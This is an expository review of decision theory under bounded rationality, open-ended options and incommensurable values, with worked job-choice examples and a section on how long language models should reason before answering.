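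Lipman's proof shows that modelling limited thinkers as optimisers need not be inconsistent, but it is less help to someone who has to make a decision. Lipman says the infinite sequence is the theorist's work and the agent does not have to think through it. But the agent still needs some view of which option on a vast list seems best, and the proof does not explain how a person would form one.

Thorstad avoids the need for a single solution by judging each level separately. Someone booking a hotel room might take the first that costs under $150, is within five miles of a conference, has three stars and serves breakfast. They might then reject an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and end up in a mediocre one for almost $150. Thorstad would say that the booking was a mistake but the method was rational, since a full comparison would have taken too much effort. People can deliberate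 only about the first few levels. If deliberating at some higher level would take more effort than it could be worth, it is rational to do nothing at that level.

This seems the most useful reply in practice, though it does not show how to tell whether a method is worth the effort. Experience can show this when similar decisions recur, as they do in shopping but rarely in choosing a career. A shopper who spends half an hour choosing vinegar can try spending one minute, and will probably find that the vinegar is just as good. Conlisk considers whether people could learn the right amount of effort in this way, and notes that the conditions are delicate. The problems must keep recurring and all call for the same effort, and the learner must actually settle on that amount.

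### People solving hard problems

Experiments with the *knapsack problem* show how well people judge when to stop. Each item has a weight and a value, and people must pick the most valuable set that stays within a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10. One item weighs 6 and is worth 10, and two others weigh 5 and are worth 8 each. The first item has the highest value for its weight, but it leaves no room for either of the others. The best choice is the other two, which are worth 16 together. With twelve items there are 4,096 possible sets, and because the best one has no feature that identifies it, a person has to rule out all the others to be certain of it.

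In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave people problems of this kind. According to *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, each problem had 10 to 12 items, and participants could try out different sets on a screen that added up the weights and values. They had five minutes per problem, could submit an answer at any time, and earned more the closer they came to the solution. They almost never used the full five minutes.

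Participants performed worse on problems that were harder by the measures computer scientists use for machines. Only a minority found the best set, and those who did often found it quickly but appeared not to realise it. Participants also kept working long after further effort stopped improving their results. Some of this extra work is understandable, because a person who cannot recognise the best answer has to guess whether a better one remains. Still, it suggests that people judged poorly what more thinking would achieve, even with a clear objective function and all the options in front of them.

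Extra effort can also be of poor quality. *Not so smart?* reports an experiment in which people attempted eight knapsack problems, twice each, with a limit of four minutes per attempt. So-called smart drugs increased participants' effort but lowered its quality.

### How long language models should reason

Many language models now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Each *token* (a word or part of a word) of this reasoning adds time and expense. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) note that longer reasoning generally improves results, but they constructed tasks on which it makes results worse.

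In one task, the prompt states that someone has an apple and an orange, adds up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks for the number of fruits. The answer is always two. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%, or to about 80% when the irrelevant material was computer code. The models' reasoning often raised the simple answer and then returned to the distractions. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and with code as the distraction it did better when told to reason for longer.

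The largest drop was in DeepSeek R1's accuracy with five distractions, which fell from 70% for its shortest responses to 30% for its longest. In this comparison, the model chose how long to reason, and the researchers ranked five responses to each question by length. A model may write more because it has already made a mistake, so the length could be a result of the error as well as a cause. When the researchers set R1's reasoning budget, the drop did not appear. Claude Opus 4 did worse with longer reasoning in both set-ups, which is better evidence that reasoning for longer lowered accuracy. These models are from the first half of 2025, and the effect may differ in newer ones.

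Training can change how much a model gains from longer reasoning. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studied models that answer questions about sound. An untrained model's accuracy fell sharply as its reasoning grew longer, and after standard training, longer reasoning brought no clear benefit. After training that also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak slightly, to 77.1%, with much shorter reasoning of about 35 to 40 tokens.

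Another step of reasoning can be worth more on some questions than on others, so no fixed length of reasoning is optimal for all of them. Researchers have therefore begun to train models to decide when to stop. *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (2026) states the ideal rule in nearly the same terms as Russell and Wefald. The model should stop when answering now is worth at least as much as taking another step and continuing optimally, counting the extra computation.

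A model has no direct access to that value, so practical methods substitute something measurable. *Settle* (2026) trains a model to stop reasoning once its answer has stopped changing, rather than at the first correct answer, which may be a lucky guess that the model would later abandon. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Lee, 2026) trains a small separate program to read the reasoning as it appears and decide when to cut it off. The program learns from examples that compare the action a model would take at each stage with the one it takes after reasoning in full. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, this reduced reasoning tokens by 42% with similar success.

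Both methods treat further reasoning as wasted when it no longer changes the answer. That works well when long reasoning is reliable. But if full reasoning leads to the wrong action, a program trained to match it will tend to reach that action sooner. Where longer reasoning makes answers worse, as in the fruit-counting task, developers would need to compare the earlier answers with correct ones.

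### The need for a single scale

All these methods assume that the quality of a decision and the time it takes can be measured on one scale. In the search example, the offers and the cost of inspecting them were in the same units. Developers of language models make a similar assumption when they decide how much accuracy justifies another thousand tokens. Simon wrote in 1955 that it would make sense to speak of an optimal degree of persistence if pay-offs and search costs shared a measure. But he argued that people generally know neither the costs of searching nor the weights to give to different values.

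For someone with plural values, even the benefit of further thought may have no definite size. The person choosing between Teacher (6 for usefulness, 7 for family time) and Surgeon (9 and 3) could spend a month finding out whether surgeons' hours are better than they seem, which might raise Surgeon's family score to 5. If the two values count equally, Teacher leads by 13 to 12, and the discovery would put Surgeon ahead by 14 to 13, so the month might be worth spending. If usefulness counts double, Surgeon already leads by 21 to 19, and the discovery would not change the choice.

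The value of the month therefore depends on the weights, so a person who has no grounds for choosing weights cannot calculate it. The methods in this section extend optimisation from the choice to the thinking before it, but they do not supply a common scale for values that lack one. The person can still satisfice, but calculating search costs will not show that the chosen minimums are right.

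## Deciding when the options and outcomes cannot all be listed

A decision is *open-ended* when nobody can list all the options and their outcomes in advance. A town that wants fewer road deaths could lower speed limits, rebuild junctions or try something no town has tried. Its planners have to invent some of the options, they may not foresee all the effects, and they have no rule for deciding when the problem is solved. In a personal decision, such as whether to become a parent, the choice may also change what the person cares about, and therefore the standard by which they judge it.

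### Planning problems compared with chess

Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, listed ten features that distinguish problems of social policy from those that scientists and engineers usually solve. They called the policy problems *wicked*, meaning tricky rather than evil, and the others *tame*. In a wicked problem:

1. Nobody can give a definitive statement of the problem.
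2. Nothing in the problem tells the planner when to stop.
3. Solutions are better or worse, not true or false.
4. No test, immediate or final, shows whether a solution has worked.
5. Every attempt has lasting effects, so planners cannot freely learn by trial and error.
6. Nobody can list all the possible solutions or all the permissible steps.
7. The problem is essentially unique.
8. The problem may be a symptom of another problem.
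9. People can explain the problem in several ways, and the explanation they choose determines which solutions they consider.
10. The planner has no right to be wrong, because other people bear the consequences.

"Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" gives finding a checkmate in five moves as an example of a tame problem. The task is clear, and so is whether the player has done it. Chess also has a finite set of rules that cover every situation. Planners have no such list of moves, and they stop when they run out of time, money or patience rather than at a clear end point like checkmate. Their mistakes are also harder to undo. A city cannot easily remove a motorway it has built as a trial, whereas a lost chess game rarely matters to anyone but the player.

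Rittel and Webber concluded that it makes no sense to talk of "optimal solutions" to social problems without severe qualifications. With those qualifications, optimisation can still be useful. Once a city has fixed its number of ambulances and decided to minimise the average response time, a computer can search for the best places to station them. Some planning problems also lack some of the ten features. For example, a town can lower a speed limit for six months, count the accidents and change it back.

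### Small and large worlds

Economists usually handle uncertainty by calculating *expected utility*. The decision-maker multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. Leonard Savage gave the best-known justification for this method in 1954, when he proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency rules acts as if they were maximising expected utility, using their own probabilities. But Binmore (2017) points out in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply the theory outside what he called a *small world*.

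*Making decisions in large worlds* describes a world as small if the decider can always consider the consequences of an action before taking it, and as large if some problems cannot be dealt with until they arise. In *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy*, Sam Savage (2020) quotes his father's remark that nobody could plan a picnic or play chess by working through every possibility in advance. The list of possibilities for chess is merely too long to examine, whereas nobody could even write one for a picnic.

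*Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* contrasts a can manufacturer, who can safely claim that no other design uses less tin, with an aircraft manufacturer designing a flight control system. For a closed cylinder of a given volume, calculus shows that the can uses the least metal when its height equals its diameter. No similar calculation identifies the best flight control system, because the conditions it will meet are too complex and uncertain.

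Binmore argues against the common view that rational people should maximise expected utility everywhere. Savage's rules require choices to be consistent, but consistent beliefs can still be inaccurate. In Binmore's reading, Savage expected people to imagine, before applying the theory, every piece of information they might later receive, ask what they would then believe, and adjust their answers until they were consistent. After that, updating the probabilities would be routine calculation. In a large world, where the possibilities cannot all be listed, nobody can finish this, so someone surprised by an unforeseen event may have good reason to rethink their probabilities from the start. Binmore compares economists who ignore this to people who apply flat geometry to the whole Earth, where the angles of a large triangle add up to more than 180 degrees.

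Sam Savage agrees that nobody can model an entire economy, but thinks small models still teach people how to reason about it. Similarly, an accountant has to know that 1 + 1 = 2, even though the job also requires watching for fraud.

Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, tries to keep expected utility for decisions whose possibilities grow unpredictably. The decision-maker draws a tree of choices and events, cuts it off where analysis becomes too difficult, and assigns an estimated value to each cut point. Chess programs do much the same when they stop a search early. After each decision, the decision-maker removes branches that are no longer possible, adds newly discovered ones and recalculates.

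One of Hammond's examples is a village that wants to deepen its well. An agency compares the cost of drilling with the benefits of more water, including the effects on local prices and wages. It may then realise that the deeper well could lower the water table under neighbouring villages, and have to decide whether to pay for a geological survey first. Hammond's procedure lets the agency add the survey to its decision tree, but the result still depends on the estimates placed where the tree is cut short. Chess programmers can check such estimates against millions of finished games, whereas an agency deepening its first well has far less evidence to check its estimates against.

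### Catch-all outcomes and growing awareness

Another way to prepare for surprises is to add an outcome called "none of the above". *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) gives the example of two medicines for the same condition. Doctors have used one for years, and the other is new and did better in tests. Each may succeed, fail or have some effect that nobody has thought of. The two medicines therefore have nine combinations of outcomes, and only four consist entirely of known outcomes.

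The decider gives the unknown outcome a probability and a value. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. The old medicine succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise fails, so its expected utility is 0.6. The new one succeeds 70% of the time, fails 20% of the time and has an unknown effect 10% of the time. If the unknown effect is worth u, the new medicine's expected utility is 0.7 + 0.1u, which is higher than 0.6 whenever u is above −1. A patient should choose the new medicine unless they think the unknown effect is, on average, at least as far below failure as success is above it.

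This makes the choice clearer, but it does not tell the patient what u should be. In Karni and Vierø's theory, u represents a person's fear or excitement about the unknown, as revealed by their choices. The same u covers both a mild rash and heart failure. The theory also leaves out the prospect of discovering new actions, such as a third treatment.

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that when people discover a new possibility, they keep the relative probabilities of the ones they already knew about. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, illustrates this with an urn. Someone expects to draw a red ball with probability 1/2, a blue one with probability 1/4 and a ball of some new colour with probability 1/4. If they then draw a green ball, red remains twice as likely as blue under the rule. The rule does not determine how to divide the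 remaining probability between green and colours still unseen.

Schipper is also concerned that the discovery may undermine the reasons for the old ratio. Suppose a detective thinks the butler twice as likely as the cook to have robbed a safe, because the butler had easier access to the key. The detective then realises that the thief could have picked the lock. Access to the key now matters less, and the two suspects may be about equally likely. A defender of the rule could reply that the original ratio compared only thefts with a key and has not changed. But the detective wants to know who robbed the safe, and can no longer rely on the old ratio to judge that.

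Philosophers disagree about how much the standard theory has to change to accommodate the discovery of new options and outcomes. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that it already accommodates such discoveries, because becoming aware of something means drawing finer distinctions among possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, accept that discoveries can change people's beliefs in radical and unpredictable ways, but argue that people can still learn to recognise when surprises are likely.

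Their example comes from Australia in the 1920s, where conservationists wanted to eradicate the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. A simple analysis would compare uprooting it by hand with releasing a moth that might eat it. That comparison leaves out the possibility that the moth would eat native plants instead, and it leaves out other options, such as a targeted chemical. The moth did eradicate the cactus, but some other introduced species turned out badly. Someone who knows this history cannot predict the next surprise, but has reason to prefer reversible options.

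### Choices that change the decider

The philosopher L. A. Paul identifies a problem that remains even if the decider can list every relevant outcome. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015), she considers someone who decides whether to have a child by imagining what parenthood would be like. She argues as follows:

1. To choose rationally, a person must be able to estimate the value of each outcome.
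2. In this case, the value depends mainly on what it is like for that person to have a child.
3. Nobody can know this before having one.
4. So a choice made on this basis is not rational, whether the person decides to have a child or not.

To support the third step, Paul adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room. However much she reads about colour, she does not know what seeing red is like, so she cannot know whether she will find it delightful or frightening. Paul calls such an experience *epistemically transformative*, because it teaches people something they could not learn any other way. Parenthood is often *personally transformative* too, because it can replace a person's core preferences.

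The reply *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that new experiences resemble familiar ones closely enough to provide partial knowledge. Someone who has looked after a baby brother, for example, knows something about being a parent. They might think there is a 70% chance that parenthood would improve their life by 10 points and a 30% chance that it would worsen their life by 5. The expected change is then 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5, or a gain of 5.5 points. To make this estimate, they need some idea of how likely they are to enjoy parenthood, but not full knowledge of what it is like.

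This seems a good answer to the first kind of transformation, since few people are as cut off from relevant experience as Mary, but it is less helpful with the second. A person who loves travel might give life with a small child a low score now and a high score after becoming a parent. Assigning probabilities to the scores does not settle whether the present or future preferences should count. In *Transformative Choices*, Chang argues that transformations caused by a later experience create no difficulty for standard approaches, and distinguishes them from cases in which the act of choosing itself changes the person.

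### Equal shares and optimised portfolios

Investment is a test of how well optimisation works when the options are known but the probabilities are not. An investor with a fixed list of assets can use Harry Markowitz's method to find the portfolio with the best balance between average return and risk. The calculation requires an average return for each asset, a measure of how much each return varies, and a measure of how each pair of assets moves together. For 25 assets, the investor has to estimate 25 + 25 + 300 = 350 numbers from past data.

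DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 such models, some of which included corrections for errors in the estimates, with the rule of putting an equal share of the money into each asset. They used seven sets of market data and judged each model on returns that came after the data used to fit it. No model was consistently better than equal shares on return relative to risk, on the value of the returns to a cautious investor, or on the amount of trading required. The errors in the estimates cancelled out the gains from optimising. For markets like the American one, they calculated that the basic model would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

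Later researchers defended optimisation. Kritzman, Page and Turkington's *In Defense of Optimization* (2010) attributed the result to estimating expected returns from short stretches of recent data. With longer histories, or even simple but plausible assumptions about returns, their optimised portfolios usually did better than equal shares. Kirby and Ostdiek's *It's All in the Timing* (2012) argued that the original comparison favoured equal shares by using portfolios that required extreme amounts of trading. Their own methods, which traded less, beat equal shares even with high trading costs.

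The evidence therefore shows that a precise calculation can do worse than a crude rule such as equal shares when its inputs are poor, and that better inputs can reverse the result. Investors also have an unusually easy problem in some respects, since they can list the assets and measure success in money.

### Options that people overlook

When people have to think of the options themselves, they miss many good ones. *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) reports five studies of decisions that mattered personally to the participants. In the first, participants thought of fewer than half of the options they would have wanted to consider. The options they missed were on average as good as the ones they thought of, so they could not assume that the best ideas had come to mind first.

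The other four studies tested a remedy, and found that participants thought of more and better options when they used their objectives as prompts. A job-seeker can do this by asking which jobs would be most useful to others, then which would leave most time for family, and then which might do both. This takes extra effort, and the search still has to stop at some point, but it is a simple way to improve a list before comparing the options.

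### Testing plans against many futures

*Robust decision-making* is a method for choosing plans when people cannot agree on the probabilities of different futures. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) of the RAND Corporation set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Analysts use a computer model to test each plan under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions. They look for the conditions in which a plan fails, revise the plan to deal with them and test it again. They keep the plans that do acceptably well in most futures, even if none of these is the best for the future that seems most likely.

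Suppose a town is choosing between two plans for its water supply. It scores the results from 0 to 100 and regards anything below 50 as unacceptable.

| Plan | Rainfall stays the same | Climate gets somewhat drier | Climate gets much drier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large reservoir | 100 | 80 | 30 | 70 |
| Small reservoir and water recycling | 70 | 65 | 60 | 65 |

The large reservoir has the higher average, but it fails if the climate gets much drier. The recycling plan is acceptable in all three futures, so it is the robust choice. The test may also suggest a new option, such as building the small reservoir now and reserving land for more capacity later.

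A defender of expected utility could say that the town has chosen the wrong scores. If a severe water shortage would be a disaster, the large reservoir should perhaps score 0 in the driest future instead of 30. Its average then falls to 60, and recycling becomes the best option under ordinary optimisation too. So a town that can agree on scores and probabilities may not need a separate method. Robust decision-making is most useful when the experts disagree about the probabilities, because it requires only a set of futures and a minimum standard.

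The choice of futures still affects the result. In the table, the large reservoir is acceptable in two of the three futures. If the analysts add ten more futures with plenty of rain, it is acceptable in 12 of 13, although neither the reservoir nor the climate has changed. The minimum standard is also a judgement, like the aspiration level in satisficing. The test cannot cover a danger that nobody has put into the model, such as a chemical that makes recycled water unsafe.

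### Long lists of options from AI systems

A language model can now suggest hundreds of careers or road-safety measures in a few minutes and describe how each might go wrong. This is an improvement, because people overlook many good options. It also weakens the case for settling for the first few ideas, since finding more takes little effort.

Programmable Mutter's *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them* reviews *The Irrational Decision*, a book by the computer scientist Ben Recht. Recht argues that people can automate problem-solving only if they can specify a clean set of actions, outcomes and measurements. This seems too strong for proposing options, which language models do usefully without such a specification, but it is more convincing for finding the best option. If a user asks a model to rank a hundred careers without saying what matters, the ranking depends on a standard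 that came from the model's training or its interpretation of the request, and the user still has to decide whether to accept that standard.

A long list of options can also be incomplete without anyone noticing, because even after a hundred suggestions the next could be better. Even a detailed description of parenthood cannot settle whether a person should judge it by their present values or by the ones they would have as a parent. If a town adopts a road design that no town has tried, its planners will learn how drivers respond only after building it.

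## Testing whether the values at stake rank the options

The person with four job offers may have a complete list and know all the relevant facts about each job, yet still be unable to say whether Teacher (6 for usefulness, 7 for family time) is better or worse than Surgeon (9 and 3). The jobs may be equally good or they may be incommensurable, and the two cases can feel much the same to them. Removing dominated options does not distinguish these cases either, as Wang (2025) points out in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. Two options can both remain when they are equally good, when they are incommensurable, or even when one is far better overall.

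### The small-improvement test

Philosophers tell the two situations apart by imagining that one option gets slightly better. Suppose a second hospital offers the same Surgeon job with slightly shorter hours, so that it scores 9 for usefulness and 3.5 for family time. The test then runs as follows:

1. Neither Teacher nor the original Surgeon job is better than the other.
2. The improved Surgeon job is better than the original, because it dominates it.
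3. The improved Surgeon job is still not better than Teacher.
4. If Teacher and the original Surgeon job were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so the improved job would be better than Teacher. Step 3 denies this.
5. So the two original jobs are not equally good. Since neither is better, they are incommensurable.

Two equal weights on a balance behave differently, because a single extra gram on either side tips it.

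The argument predates the philosophical debate about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at a version about preferences in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published one in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. In the best-known example, from 1986, the philosopher Joseph Raz compared a successful career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist.

The conclusion follows if "better than" is transitive, so disputes centre on steps 1 and 3, which are the decider's own judgements. Someone who gives the two values equal weight will reject step 1, because Teacher then wins by 13 to 12. The test can rule out equality but can't establish it. If an extra half-point does make Surgeon the better job, the original jobs may have been equal, or they may have been neither equal nor ranked, with half a point being enough to make Surgeon better. Two options are equally good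 only if any improvement to one, however small, would make it better than the other.

### A range of permissible weights

The same pattern appears if the decider accepts a range of weights instead of just one. Let w be the weight on usefulness and 1 − w the weight on family time. Teacher scores 6w + 7(1 − w), or 7 − w. Surgeon scores 3 + 6w, and the improved Surgeon job scores 3.5 + 5.5w. Suppose any w from 0.4 to 0.7 is permissible, meaning a reasonable person could adopt it.

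| Weight on usefulness | Teacher | Surgeon | Improved Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 6.60 | 5.40 | 5.70 |
| 0.50 | 6.50 | 6.00 | 6.25 |
| 0.55 | 6.45 | 6.30 | 6.53 |
| 0.60 | 6.40 | 6.60 | 6.80 |
| 0.70 | 6.30 | 7.20 | 7.35 |

Suppose one job is better than another only if it scores higher at every permissible weight, and two jobs are equally good only if they score the same at every permissible weight. The improved Surgeon job is then better than the original. But Teacher scores higher than the original at weights below about 0.57 and higher than the improved job at weights below about 0.54, and it scores lower than each at higher weights. So neither Surgeon job is better than, worse than or equal to Teacher.

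The gap is much wider than half a point, since a Surgeon job with a usefulness score of 9 stays unranked against Teacher for any family score between 0 and 5. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* examines versions of the test with large improvements, which are attractive because a gap that remains after a large improvement is harder to attribute to rough scoring.

The result depends on which weights are permissible. If they ran only from 0.4 to 0.5, Teacher would be better than Surgeon, and if they ran from 0.6 to 0.7, Surgeon would be better. The ends of the range are also hard to justify, since someone who accepts 0.4 has little reason to reject 0.39. The arithmetic does not explain why several weights are permissible. Philosophers have offered at least five explanations, two of which deny that the options are incommensurable.

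### Ignorance and the case for comparability

Perhaps one weight is correct and the decider does not know which, in which case the judgement made at step 1 or step 3 of the test is mistaken. The philosopher Donald Regan held that for any two things described in enough detail, either one is better or they are exactly equal in value. Defenders of this view point out that comparing careers involves many considerations at once, so people can easily be wrong when they judge that neither is better.

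The philosopher Ruth Chang replies that some choices stay hard even when the chooser has nothing left to learn. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) describes her example of someone who has tasted both apple pie and lemon sorbet and cares only about which tastes better to them. Neither tastes better, and adding whipped cream improves the pie without making it taste better than the sorbet. The person is the authority on their own tastes, so ignorance does not seem to explain the difficulty. This argument is weaker than it seems, because someone can know how two desserts taste and still be a poor judge of small differences in how much they enjoy them.

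*The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2022) gives another defence of complete rankings, based on how comparative words work. If someone says that Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, listeners infer that Kyle's is better. That inference would be invalid if the papers could be incomparable, because neither of two incomparable papers is as good as the other.

Their second argument starts from the principle that a good thing is better than a thing of the same kind that is not good. If two careers as a clarinettist differ only by $10 a year in salary, people who believe in incomparability will usually accept that some legal career is incomparable with both. There should still be such a legal career when both salaries are so low that the better-paid clarinet career is only just good and the other just fails to be. But if that legal career is good, it is better than the clarinet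 career that is not good. If it isn't good, the good clarinet career is better. Either way, the legal career is comparable with one of the two.

Believers in incomparability can consistently reject the principle. Suppose a job counts as good only if it scores at least 6.2 at every permissible weight. Teacher is then good, since its lowest score is 6.3, and Surgeon is not, since its score falls to 5.4. Yet Teacher is not better than Surgeon. Those who reject the principle must therefore accept that a good job is not always better than one that isn't good, which Dorr and colleagues find plainly false. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) answers the arguments that rest on this principle and maintains that incomparability is possible.

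Dorr and colleagues think that hard cases are borderline cases of a vague word, and they do not conclude that a more knowledgeable decider could always find the better career. They also note that their opponents often hedge, saying for instance that people "might claim" that neither option is better.

### Vagueness

Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle whether they are bald. The philosopher John Broome argues that "better" is vague in the same way, and that this explains all apparent incommensurability. His chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's collection *Value Incommensurability* (2022) uses the term *sharpening* for one acceptable way of making a vague word precise. A statement is definitely true if it is true under every sharpening.

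Each weight from 0.4 to 0.7 can serve as a sharpening of "better job". "Teacher is better than Surgeon" is true under some weights and false under others, so it is neither definitely true nor definitely false. But every weight ranks one job above the other or makes them equal, so it is definitely true that one is better or they are equally good, although it is indefinite which.

One advantage of this view is that it adds no further kind of gap, since everyone already accepts that "better" is vague. Broome's main argument is that vagueness also explains why the case for an option grows as the option improves. The original Surgeon job beats Teacher at weights above 0.57, and the improved one at weights above 0.54, so the improved job beats Teacher under more sharpenings, though not all. If Surgeon were definitely neither better than, worse than, nor equal to Teacher, the same would be true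 of the improved job, and the half-point improvement would seem to make no difference to how Surgeon compares with Teacher.

Broome used to rely on a stronger argument. His *collapsing principle* said that if Y is definitely not better than X, but it is not definite that X is not better than Y, then X is definitely better than Y. This principle leaves no room for incommensurability apart from vagueness, but it has exceptions. The philosopher Luke Elson likes to take holidays in large countries and has no further preferences about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, while France may or may not be better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better, and therefore definitely large. Applied to China and France, it implies that France is definitely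 not large. Broome accepts this counterexample and now treats the principle only as some evidence for his view.

Chang objects that hard choices do not feel like borderline cases. People can settle by stipulation whether a man with thinning hair is bald, and nothing of substance is left to argue about. But two people who disagree about whether to become a teacher or a surgeon seem to disagree about something real. Dorr and colleagues reply that "good career" is vague too, and that disputes about exactly which careers count as good seem no less real. This is a fair answer, because a vague standard can apply to a choice that matters a great deal, even though the word "vague" may suggest that a question is trivial.

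### Incomparability and parity

Raz concluded from the test that if neither career is better and they are not equally good, they cannot be compared at all. He also argued that some relationships depend on refusing certain comparisons. Most people would be indignant if a stranger offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. In Raz's view, this is because believing that companionship and money are incommensurable is part of being capable of that kind of companionship, not because companionship is worth more than any sum. Chang objects that Raz's account makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. The account also helps little with Teacher and Surgeon, since people don't find it insulting to compare the two careers' hours.

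Chang accepts the small-improvement test but rejects Raz's conclusion. The test shows that none of the three familiar relations holds between the options. That makes them incomparable only if no other relation is possible, and Chang proposes a fourth, parity. She uses the *chaining argument* to argue that options on a par are comparable. In her example, Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor, and a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, leads from the bad one to Michelangelo. She holds that if two items of very different kinds can be compared, slightly changing one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable. So Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

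The same argument works for the jobs. Teacher is clearly better than a Surgeon job scoring 5 for usefulness and 3 for family time. Raising that job's usefulness score by 0.1 at a time produces the original Surgeon offer after 40 steps. If no single step can make the two jobs incomparable, Teacher is comparable with the original Surgeon offer. Since neither is better and they are not equal, they must be on a par.

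This resembles the fallacy of concluding that a heap of sand will always remain a heap because removing one grain never seems to change that. With weights from 0.4 to 0.7, Teacher stops being better once the Surgeon job's usefulness passes about 7.7, so one small step does end the ranking. Chang has to accept that such a step can change "worse" into "on a par", and a critic can ask why it could not instead change "worse" into "incomparable". The chaining argument therefore makes parity a possibility without showing that it is the right description.

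Derek Parfit suggested a similar relation, which he called imprecise equality. If a literary jury finds a poet and a novelist imprecisely equal, a slightly better poet need not beat the novelist. Parfit insisted that the imprecision would remain even if the jury knew all the facts, and that it did not come from vague words.

### Several permissible rankings

Wlodek Rabinowicz explains the test in terms of reasonable preferences. One option is better than another if reason requires everyone to prefer it. Two options are on a par if a person may reasonably prefer either. On this account, someone who weights usefulness at 0.4 and prefers Teacher makes no mistake, and neither does someone who weights it at 0.7 and prefers Surgeon. But both must prefer the improved Surgeon job to the original. This is the most natural reading of the range of weights, and it explains how two well-informed people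 can disagree without either being wrong.

Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz have used the same model to describe how close one option comes to being better than another. An option can be almost better if nearly all permissible rankings favour it. In the table, Teacher ranks above Surgeon across about 57% of the range of weights, so it is not close to being better. This percentage counts all weights in the range equally, which is a further judgement.

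Dorr and colleagues find a problem at the edge of the range. A Surgeon job with a family score of exactly 5 ties with Teacher at a weight of 0.4 and wins at every other permissible weight. Everyone is then rationally required either to prefer this job or to be indifferent, but not required to prefer it. So the job is at least as good as Teacher, and Teacher is not at least as good as the job, yet the job is not better. This conflicts with the ordinary meaning of "better". Rabinowicz appears willing to accept the result. It is a drawback, though it arises only when some permissible rankings tie two options and all the others favour the same one.

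### What each explanation implies for a decider

| Explanation | Relation between Teacher and Surgeon | Consequence for the decider |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better, or they are equal, but the decider cannot tell | Further facts or thought may reveal the better job |
| Vagueness | One of the usual relations holds, but it is indefinite which | At least one choice is only borderline permissible, and choosing Surgeon becomes more permissible as the job improves |
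| Incomparability | None | For Raz, reasons support both jobs, so either choice is justified |
| Parity | A fourth relation | The decider can commit to one job, and the commitment adds a reason for it |
| Several permissible rankings | A person may reasonably prefer either | The decider can adopt any permissible ranking, but should not let their preferences run in a circle |

Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that a coin flip is permissible when a choice is hard because of uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, but that parity between the options never makes it permissible. Wang thinks tossing a coin is unfitting in a grave case but perfectly appropriate for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, even if the two cities are incommensurable. That seems right, and it suggests that whether a coin flip is appropriate depends more on the stakes than on which theory of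 hard choices is correct. The most important practical difference is between ignorance and the other four explanations, since only ignorance gives the decider a reason to keep trying to find out which job is better.

### Experiments on incomplete preferences

Economists have asked the related question of whether people's preferences are complete. They cannot tell from an ordinary choice. As Goodman notes, if Alice picks the apple pie, she may think it is better than the sorbet, equally good, or on a par with it. Experimenters therefore give people something to do besides choosing one option.

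In 2006 Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer let people postpone a choice for a small fee. Someone who is indifferent between the options has no reason to pay, because taking either one at once would be just as good. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences were significantly incomplete. But people may also postpone for other reasons, such as hoping to learn something or disliking commitment.

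*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) compared people who had to choose with people who could defer. Most of those who deferred departed from standard utility maximisation because they sometimes hesitated, not because their choices were inconsistent. For most of these people, a model with transitive but incomplete preferences fitted the data better than a model with complete preferences.

Ties are common too, and researchers who ignore them may mistake indifference for a gap in preferences. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) showed 138 people 50 menus of consumer goods and let them choose more than one item from each. Choosing two items together suggests indifference between them. Most participants came close to maximising a utility function, and their choices revealed at least one non-trivial tie, typically more than three. Complete preferences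 with ties therefore describe most people's choices of everyday goods fairly well.

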